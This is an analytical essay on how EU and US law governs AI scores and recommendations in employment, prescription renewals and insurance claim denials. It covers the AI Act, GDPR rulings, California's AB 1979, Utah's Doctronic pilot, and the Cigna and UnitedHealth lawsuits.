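A 29-year-old midfielder's contract ends in June 2028. His club uses software that rates players' risk of long injuries over the next three years, and it rates his risk as "high". He hoped for a three-year contract, but the club offers him one year. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI in employment, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether that includes a club's injury score, so the following analysis is interpretation.

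The player is almost certainly a worker. EU law defines a worker as someone who provides services for pay under another's direction for a certain time, which fits a professional footballer. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied workers' right to free movement to footballers in *Bosman* (1995), when it ruled against transfer fees for players whose contracts had ended. That case wasn't about AI, but the category in Annex III is at least as broad. It covers employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An unpaid amateur would probably fall outside it.

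Whether the software is high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Employment* describes the high-risk category as including recruitment and decisions that affect the terms of work.

| The club uses the score to | Closest wording in Annex III | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to sign a player | Recruitment or selection | Strong |
| Set the length of a contract or end it | Decisions on the terms or termination of work | Strong |
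| Pick the team for Saturday | Allocating tasks by personal traits, or evaluating performance | Arguable |
| Plan exercises with a physiotherapist | None clearly | Weak |

"Selection" in the first row means choosing whom to hire. Picking a team resembles allocating tasks, but a coach could argue that the score reflects a player's physical condition that week, whereas Annex III concerns behaviour and lasting characteristics. The contract decision is a much clearer case. One of the European Commission's examples of a recruitment system checks job applicants' backgrounds and rates them "low", "medium" or "high risk", much as the club's software rates players.

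The club can't avoid the high-risk classification just by having its sporting director make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation on 19 May, interpret the employment category broadly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, they make clear that human involvement alone doesn't change a system's classification. The Act's exception for minor tasks also doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes predicting a worker's health from personal data.

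The club has a better argument if the vendor sold the software only for managing training loads, because the classification depends on the vendor's intended purpose, which may not be high-risk. But under Article 25, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The club would then have to meet the developer's duties for a model it didn't build. The vendor would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the contract can be enough to do this, so a club should check for it before using the score in a negotiation.

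If the employment category applies, the club must tell the player and the workers' representatives about the system before using it, assign a competent overseer and keep the logs. The player could also ask for an explanation under Article 86. The club might answer that it offered a one-year contract because of his two hamstring tears, his wages and the software's rating, and that the rating counted for more than the club doctor's report. He would then know what to dispute. A SHAP chart wouldn't give him this information, because it explains the rating but doesn't show how much the director relied on it. Article 86 doesn't entitle him to a new decision or a longer contract. Being left out of one match probably wouldn't affect him significantly enough to qualify him for an explanation.

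The amended AI Act still lets national laws and collective agreements give workers more protection than the Act itself requires, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Players' unions could use this provision when they negotiate over data.

### Decisions that only a computer makes

Data-protection law gives the player and the patient some rights that don't depend on Annex III. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example where the person explicitly consents, but the rules are stricter for health data. Where an exception applies because of consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

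This may help the player even though the sporting director made the decision. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice weakened the defence that a person made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how the scoring worked, but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

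The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no effective way to find out why she was refused, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency could have said it hadn't decided anything.

By the same reasoning, a vendor's injury score could count as an automated decision if the club almost always follows it. A court might check whether the club has ever given a long contract to a player with a high score. The player would then have quite a strong case, because an injury score is health data. The club might rely on his consent, but regulators often doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

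Applying the ruling to the hospital is harder. If the software clears a scan and no radiologist looks at it, the decision is solely automated. If a radiologist reads every scan and agrees with the software 98% of the time, the radiologist may be approving its results without thinking, or the software may be very good and the radiologist may be checking it carefully. A court can't tell which is true from the rate of agreement. What the radiologist does when the software is wrong would be better evidence, but the hospital would need a record of those cases.

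*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her poorly. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, because an ordinary person can't use it. The company may be able to comply by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data-protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

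For the midfielder, such an explanation might be that the software would have rated him "medium" without his second hamstring tear. He could check whether the club had recorded the tear under the right date, or had mistaken a bruise for a tear. The explanation would be true of the model if the vendor did the calculation properly, but it wouldn't establish that the tear makes him more likely to get injured.

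Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. It is therefore mainly useful for decisions that the GDPR rule doesn't cover because a person played a real part in them.

### Patients' rights and the case for risk-based rules

Ploug and colleagues (2026) object that risk-based rules neglect patients' own rights. With the CT software, for example, the AI Act imposes duties on the company and the hospital, but it doesn't entitle the patient to know about the software, refuse it or get an explanation of its part in the diagnosis. The patient can complain to a regulator, which may act against the product without answering the patient's question.

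In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that to do so they need information about the data it used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and the health professionals divided the work. Most of this overlaps with what a company must give a hospital under Article 13 of the AI Act, but under their proposal the patient would be able to demand it.

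The argument for the risk-based approach is that it protects people who can't protect themselves. An unconscious patient can't ask for an explanation, and most conscious patients wouldn't know how to use a list of validation results. The European Union describes the high-risk requirements as a response to risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy, which a developer can test for before anyone is harmed. In the pneumonia case, an individual right to an explanation would have achieved little, because a patient with asthma would have learned that the condition lowered her predicted risk and might have gone home reassured. Someone inspecting the model for all patients was much more likely to find the problem.

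But this is an argument for safety rules, and Ploug and colleagues object that safety rules aren't enough. A patient may have reasons to refuse software that a regulator considers safe, such as privacy or a wish for a second human opinion. The two approaches can coexist, as they do in employment, where Annex III systems are subject to both safety duties and the right in Article 86.

Extra rights would add to the cost of complying with a law that critics already blame for keeping useful tools from European doctors. ICT&health's Dutch article *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI platform which 42% of American doctors reportedly use, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026. The company said it couldn't realistically meet the obligations for high-risk systems. Those obligations hadn't taken effect in April, so the withdrawal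 is better evidence that companies fear the costs than of how large the costs will be.

Extending Article 86 to medical devices would probably cost much less than the existing duties. The hospital would have to tell the patient that software had read the scan, what the software had marked, and whether the radiologist agreed. It could do this as easily for an opaque model as for an interpretable one, if someone had recorded the radiologist's decision.

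## California and Utah: must a licensed clinician decide?

The EU's AI Act requires a hospital to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI, but it doesn't settle how much of each decision those people must make themselves. California and Utah have taken different approaches. California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bans AI from independently doing clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Utah has agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions, with physicians eventually checking only a sample of the renewals.

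### What AB 1979 requires

The law requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care (enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). Licensed providers include nurses as well as doctors. The law covers any AI whose predictions or recommendations aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. This includes sepsis alerts and a language model's advice on antibiotics, whether or not the FDA regulates either as a device.

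These organisations also may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A clinic couldn't have a receptionist assess chest pain by following a chatbot's instructions if the law reserves that assessment for a nurse or doctor. Trainees can still use AI in supervised courses that lead to a licence.

The law exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders and messages about updates to a health record. Software can therefore tell a patient that her potassium result has arrived, but only a licensed person can decide whether the result means she should stop taking a drug.

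Physicians who violate the law answer to the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant board can seek an injunction or restraining order. The law sets no fine for breaching these duties. The main duty falls on organisations, but the medical boards license physicians, so a hospital that pressured its doctors to approve advice without reading it might escape any specific penalty, although regulators keep their other existing powers.

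The law doesn't cover a coach's injury dashboard because a football club is not a health facility, clinic or physician's office. It would probably cover a club doctor who treats players in such an office.

### How the duty weakened

The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill and wanted a stricter one. Its March fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026), describes a ban on AI in any health care activity that requires a licensed professional's clinical judgement. After significant opposition, legislators replaced an early ban on AI that would "replace the use of professional judgment", according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the 23 April draft.

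| | Draft of 23 April | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | The organisation must ensure the result | It must take reasonable steps to ensure it |
| Decisions that follow AI output | No clinical decision may rest solely on the output | AI may not independently perform a licensed function |
| The clinician's judgement | The clinician must exercise it when reviewing and approving | The clinician must retain the ability to exercise it |
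| Penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus injunctions for unlicensed practice | Board jurisdiction over physicians, plus injunctions for unlicensed practice |

The official digests collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators weakened the duty in two steps. They first changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". Later they deleted the bar on decisions based solely on AI output and added the phrase "reasonable steps". Intermediate versions would also have extended an existing crime to facilities and clinics that broke the new rules, but that provision does not appear in the final digest.

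### Approving recommendations in batches

A physician finishes an afternoon clinic with 60 AI-recommended prescription renewals waiting. She selects them all and approves them in six minutes without opening a record. (The example is invented.)

Under the April draft, her clinic would probably have broken the law, because the decisions rested solely on the software's output and nobody exercised judgement when approving them. Under the enacted law, the clinic can argue that it complied, because she could have opened any record, refused any renewal and taken longer without being punished. The law doesn't set a minimum time per case, limit batch size or require reasons to be recorded.

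A regulator could reply that a doctor needs more than a refuse button to be able to judge. If the clinic's schedule allows six minutes for 60 renewals, she is like the Polish job-centre advisers, who had the authority to overrule an algorithm but little time to do it. The regulator might also argue that the AI "independently" renewed the prescriptions because her click added nothing. The law doesn't define "independently", so boards and courts will have to decide what it covers.

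The physician's own duties are stricter than the clinic's. The Medical Board notes in its analysis that California already requires physicians to perform an appropriate examination and have a medical indication before prescribing. The Board could therefore discipline a physician for careless approvals even if the clinic had met its duty under AB 1979. That would put much of the risk on the physician, who may have no control over the schedule.

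Still, the April wording would have been hard to enforce. An inspector couldn't tell careful approvals from careless ones by counting them, as with the radiologist who almost always agrees with the software. A hospital can't ensure that every doctor thinks independently, but it can control staffing, software and discipline. The draft also counted patient education and handovers between staff as clinical decisions, so it would have applied to much routine writing. Legislators could have kept the final duty and added conditions that an inspector can measure, such as a cap on batches and regular tests with planted errors.

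### Nurses, physicians and two related bills

The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, cited the 2023 Michigan experiment in its support. In a statement in a second Medical Board of California *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version of the bill, she noted that biased AI had made clinicians less accurate and that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". This is awkward evidence for the law that passed, because the clinicians in the experiment were free to use their own judgement.

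SB 503, another bill from the same legislative session, addressed bias in the tools. Its 2025 version would have required developers and the organisations using their tools to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable bias. That approach fits the Michigan results better, because it is meant to correct the model before a clinician sees its output.

The March version of AB 2575, described in the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026), would have required organisations to give information about an AI tool to anyone using it or viewing its output. This included a notice that workers providing direct care could override the tool if, in their judgement and within their scope of practice, an override was appropriate for the patient. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. A nurse in California will therefore have a right to independent judgement, but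 AB 1979 doesn't require her employer to mention it. A hospital could still post such a notice at little cost as one of its reasonable steps.

In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union National Nurses United urged Newsom to sign both bills, describing them as protecting patients and defending nurses' professional judgement. Physicians' groups were more doubtful. The Medical Board's spring analysis of AB 1979 lists the California Radiological Society as opposed and the California Medical Association as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. The July version no longer lists the medical association as an opponent, and it lists the radiologists' opposition as conditional. The Medical Board took a neutral position. The state's hospitals were also neutral after the amendments, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979*.

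### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Its contract with Doctronic dates from October 2025, although the state announced it in January 2026. The contract ran for 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

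The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is signed, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lists 192 drugs and drug combinations. Many are common long-term treatments, such as statins for cholesterol, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

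A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests. If the renewal fits its guidelines, the system sends the prescription to a pharmacy, which can see that it came from an AI system.

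It must pass the case to a physician if the prescription records show a newer dose or schedule, if information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The contract doesn't give the thresholds at which a case becomes too complex.

Physicians' review of the system's decisions decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
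|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying a Politico report, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract says 250 patients in total, which is a much weaker test. If those patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, reviewers would see only one or two for each drug. Without an even spread, they could finish phase one without seeing anyone who takes flecainide.

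In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing promised that the system must also show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. The contract lists safety measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for the system to meet.

Doctronic must log every decision point, so an investigator should be able to trace a bad renewal. Patients have less access, because the contract exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to give them their medical records. Under the contract, the state also won't discipline a physician for relying on the AI if the physician was only the named prescriber. In the later phases, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a physician who had not seen it before it reached the pharmacy.

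The contract doesn't require malpractice insurance, but Doctronic says it has bought a policy that explicitly covers the AI system (Medical Economics, 2026). Injured patients keep their right to sue, but it is unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally bears. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled this, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to.

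### Objections and early results

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the project only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the project immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this may stay on outdated treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason doesn't answer an objection to the later phases.

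The evidence behind the launch was thin. Utah officials said a study of 500 urgent-care cases had helped persuade them. The AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of those cases, but its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81%. Doctronic's own team did the study, and treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

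The first five months of the pilot provide more relevant figures. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, those percentages give:

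| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| AI referred the case | 193 | 87 (thought the referral unnecessary) |

The referrals seem useful, since physicians had concerns about far more of the cases the AI referred than of those it would have renewed. But without prior review, the AI would have sent the pharmacy 65 prescriptions that a physician wanted to look into first. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post by a doctor who works on health AI, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. At that rate, the 65 would fall to about 22.

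Agreement is also a weak measure of safety. The reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. They also knew its recommendation, which may have influenced them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review, which would be more convincing if its physicians decided from the full medical record before seeing the AI's answer.

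In an update from about April, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

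The pilot was still in phase one in August, with a physician approving every renewal, so these results can't show what happens without that approval. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considered whether to require access to patients' full health records. It compared the advantages of full access with the information that American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

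Utah has extended the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements announced on 5 October. One covers refills by another company, and another exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders. In the third, Nolla Health's system will handle prescription treatment for acne, which goes beyond renewing what a doctor has already chosen. Mello had warned of such "scope creep", in which a system gains new functions with less scrutiny than it first received.

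Doctronic's later phases would probably be illegal in California. Under AB 1979, a clinic there couldn't let AI renew prescriptions independently, and a technology company that wasn't a clinic would be subject to the older rule that only a licensed human can practise medicine.

### Individual judgement or measured performance

The argument for having a clinician judge every renewal is that a renewal can look simpler than it is. In a letter about the Utah pilot, the American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. A patient on a water tablet might answer every question accurately and still not mention dizziness, because she blames it on her age. A doctor who knows her might ask about it before renewing the prescription, whereas a later audit could only find the problem afterwards.

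In support of Utah's model, Doctronic's proposal states that clinicians frequently renew prescriptions with no clinical interaction, or by going through a standard set of questions. If so, an AI system that asks every patient about side effects may be more careful than a clinician who signs in a hurry. Access to care also matters, because all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and patients who run out of medicine can be harmed. The Utah Department of Commerce adds that a time-limited test gives the state data before it changes the law permanently.

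Sampling can find common errors but is poor at finding rare ones. If 100 of 2,000 renewals in a month were faulty, a 5% sample would contain about five of them, enough to raise an alarm. If only four were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all four about 81% of the time, and a 10% sample about 66% of the time. Reviewing every case at the start also has limits. If 250 patients pass through phase one without a serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% (3 divided by 250). After 1,250 patients without one, that upper limit falls to 0.24%.

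Reviewing every case would stop those four dangerous renewals only if the physicians noticed them. Researchers could measure how often physicians notice errors by planting some, such as a missed drug interaction, in the queue of renewals at a normal working pace. Catching nine in ten would strongly support California's approach. If physicians caught only three in ten, individual review would mostly add delay, and the state would do better to have them work on referred cases and careful audits instead.

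Utah would also need to show that patients do at least as well under its model. A trial could randomly assign patients to renewal by a physician or by the AI with sampling, then compare hospital admissions, overdue blood tests and days without medicine. The trial would have to be large because serious harm from a renewal is uncommon. It should report results separately for the riskier drugs.

The answer may well differ between drugs. The allergy tablet cetirizine and the blood thinner apixaban are both on Doctronic's list and get the same review. A mistaken renewal of cetirizine will rarely do much harm, so reviewing a sample of renewals seems adequate. The right dose of apixaban can depend on a patient's age, weight and kidney function, and a wrong dose can cause a serious bleed or a stroke. Until a trial shows otherwise, a physician should check apixaban renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

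## Insurance denials, mock juries and responsibility for a reviewed decision

American health insurers had to keep doctors in charge of certain decisions long before California passed AB 1979. In many states, an insurer may refuse to pay on medical grounds only after one of its own doctors has reviewed the claim. Customers of Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, have sued, accusing them of leaving those decisions to software. By late August 2026, neither court had ruled on whether they had done so.

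### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which the company will cover them. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with a diagnosis that isn't listed for it, Cigna's software marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, then signs the denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described internal records of this process. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. If that doctor had spent five minutes on each, the work would have taken about five years full-time.

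The 1.2-second average is a poor guide to the time spent on any particular claim. If the doctors had spent ten minutes on one claim in every thousand, the others would have averaged only about 0.6 seconds each. The records also cover only denials, so they don't show how often a doctor disagreed with the list.

PxDx is easy to interpret because anyone with the list can see why it rejected a claim. But former employees said the medical directors didn't see patients' records, so they couldn't judge whether a test made sense for a particular person.

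The process saved money partly because it avoided individual review. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process in the usual way, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Reviewing each claim properly might well have cost more.

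Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company calls PxDx an industry-standard process similar to those used by the agency that runs Medicare. According to ProPublica, the government's system rejects claims for coding errors but not on medical grounds. The label matters less than the plaintiffs' main complaint that their plans promised a medical director's review and they didn't get one.

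Customers sued in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, a judge at this stage considers whether the claims are plausible, not whether they are true.

The judge did examine evidence on one point. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so those three lost their PxDx claims. The missing letters therefore decided part of the case in favor of Cigna, which kept the records.

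The court also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. The remaining claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of customers. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

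### UnitedHealth's length-of-stay forecasts

The UnitedHealth dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that uses data on earlier patients to forecast, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. They allege that UnitedHealth ended patients' coverage using the forecasts in place of doctors' judgment.

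Their complaint, filed in November 2023, also alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, appeals overturned fewer than 2 in 1,000 denials. The error rate among denials that nobody appealed could be much lower than 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors, who make every denial without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecasts to plan patients' discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient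 still needs the facility.

Even if this account is accurate, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16 instead of day 25, which she would have chosen without the forecast. The patient then faces a possible denial nine days earlier. A physician may decide the case independently, but the forecast has determined when that happens. An auditor couldn't learn this from the physician's signature, but might from a log of how the coordinator chose the date.

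The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The case is now mainly a contract dispute over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the nH Predict tool in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both together, the increase can't show how much the tool contributed.

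The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of its internal AI review board, and the performance and pay records of the staff who recommend care. The judge didn't require the source code, data or rules, because she didn't consider them relevant to the contract claims. That seems sensible, since staff incentives are better evidence than the model's code of how much freedom a reviewer had. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that the company must identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

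In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence for a class action. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the premiums it had filed with regulators, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

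### What the law requires of an insurer's reviewer

When Cigna's customers sued, California already required a competent licensed professional to make medical-necessity denials. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules for AI. Other states have since passed their own laws, and the agency that runs Medicare has explained how its rules apply to algorithms.

| Rule | What the reviewer must do | Limit on software |
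|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Make the denial, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | May not replace a provider's decision or rely only on group data |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Review a planned medical-necessity denial, with expertise suited to the service | May assist, but the decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances |
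| Arizona, HB 2175 (from July 2026) | Review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement | The reviewer may not rely solely on any other source's recommendation |
| Texas, SB 815 (from September 2025) | No new duty | May not make a denial, even partly |

Arizona's law addresses batch signing most clearly. It covers recommendations from any source, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is a list and not AI. Texas restricts the software more strictly, but its law could still lead to disputes over whether a tool that only schedules reviews "partly" makes the denials that follow.

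Medicare's February 2024 guidance addresses forecasts like nH Predict's almost directly. An insurer may use software to predict a length of stay, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. Before ending coverage, it must reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. The Minnesota plaintiffs can't simply sue under this rule, so the agency that runs Medicare is mainly responsible for enforcing it. State insurance laws also have a large gap because they generally don't bind health plans that employers fund themselves.

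None of these rules sets a minimum review time for each case. An insurer could technically comply by having a doctor open every file and agree with every recommendation, so an inspector needs to know what happened during the review.

### What a decision record can prove

One insurance claim in ProPublica's report shows what a good record would need to contain. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". The table shows an invented record of that denial, based on ProPublica's description of PxDx.

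| Field | Entry | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Codes for bone pain and a vitamin D test; no medical notes | The software didn't use the patient's history | Whether the history would have changed the result |
| Model version | PxDx list, January 2022 edition | Which diagnoses Cigna accepted for the test that day | Whether the list was medically sound |
| Output | "No match: deny" | What the software recommended | What the reviewer would have decided alone |
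| Explanation shown | "Diagnosis not listed for this test" | What was available on the screen | Whether the reviewer read it |
| Time spent | Batch of 50, open for 10 seconds; no files opened | That nobody reviewed this case properly | Which claims, if any, the reviewer noticed |
| Action and reason | Denied; "not medically necessary" | Which decision the reviewer's account submitted | Why the test was unnecessary |

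Here the short time in the time field would be strong evidence that the reviewer didn't properly consider the case, but a long time wouldn't prove that they did, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. With a more complex model, the explanation field would have a further weakness, because the text on the screen might not match how the model reached its output. The version field matters most when the insurer later changes the list or retrains the model, because testing the current version might not reproduce the denial.

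The most useful evidence in the real dispute was a written reason. Cigna first denied van Terheyden's claim as "not medically necessary", which gave him nothing specific to dispute. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no "previously documented Vitamin D deficiency". He could challenge that reason, because doctors usually document a deficiency by doing the test. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

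The independent reviewer also noted that the test had confirmed a deficiency. That supports the original doctor's suspicion, but a test can be reasonable even if its result is normal. A fair record would therefore preserve what the doctor knew when ordering the test and store the result separately. Otherwise, a later reviewer may judge the decision by the test result.

A name and timestamp prove only that someone used that account to approve something at that time. Fifty denials with the same timestamp are strong evidence against individual review. If the denials are three minutes apart, the reviewer may have read each file or may have approved them between phone calls without reading them. Tests with planted errors, as suggested for prescription renewals, would provide better evidence of whether reviewers read the files, as long as the errors never reach a patient.

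A signature can also shift blame onto someone who had little power to disagree. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. A record with only the doctor's name would make a bad denial look like one person's carelessness. The record should also show the size of the queue, any targets, whether the reviewer could open the patient's file, and how managers responded to earlier disagreements. These details would also protect a California physician who faces 60 prescription renewals at the end of a clinic.

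### How mock jurors assign fault

An AI system's log can also become evidence in a malpractice case, for example, if it records that software flagged a tumour and the radiologist dismissed it. In the United States, a patient must generally show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to provide the care that a reasonable doctor would have, and so caused an injury.

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how people judge such choices in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

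When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar reduction in blame. Participants therefore seem to have treated the AI's advice, as well as normal practice, as some evidence of what a reasonable doctor would do.

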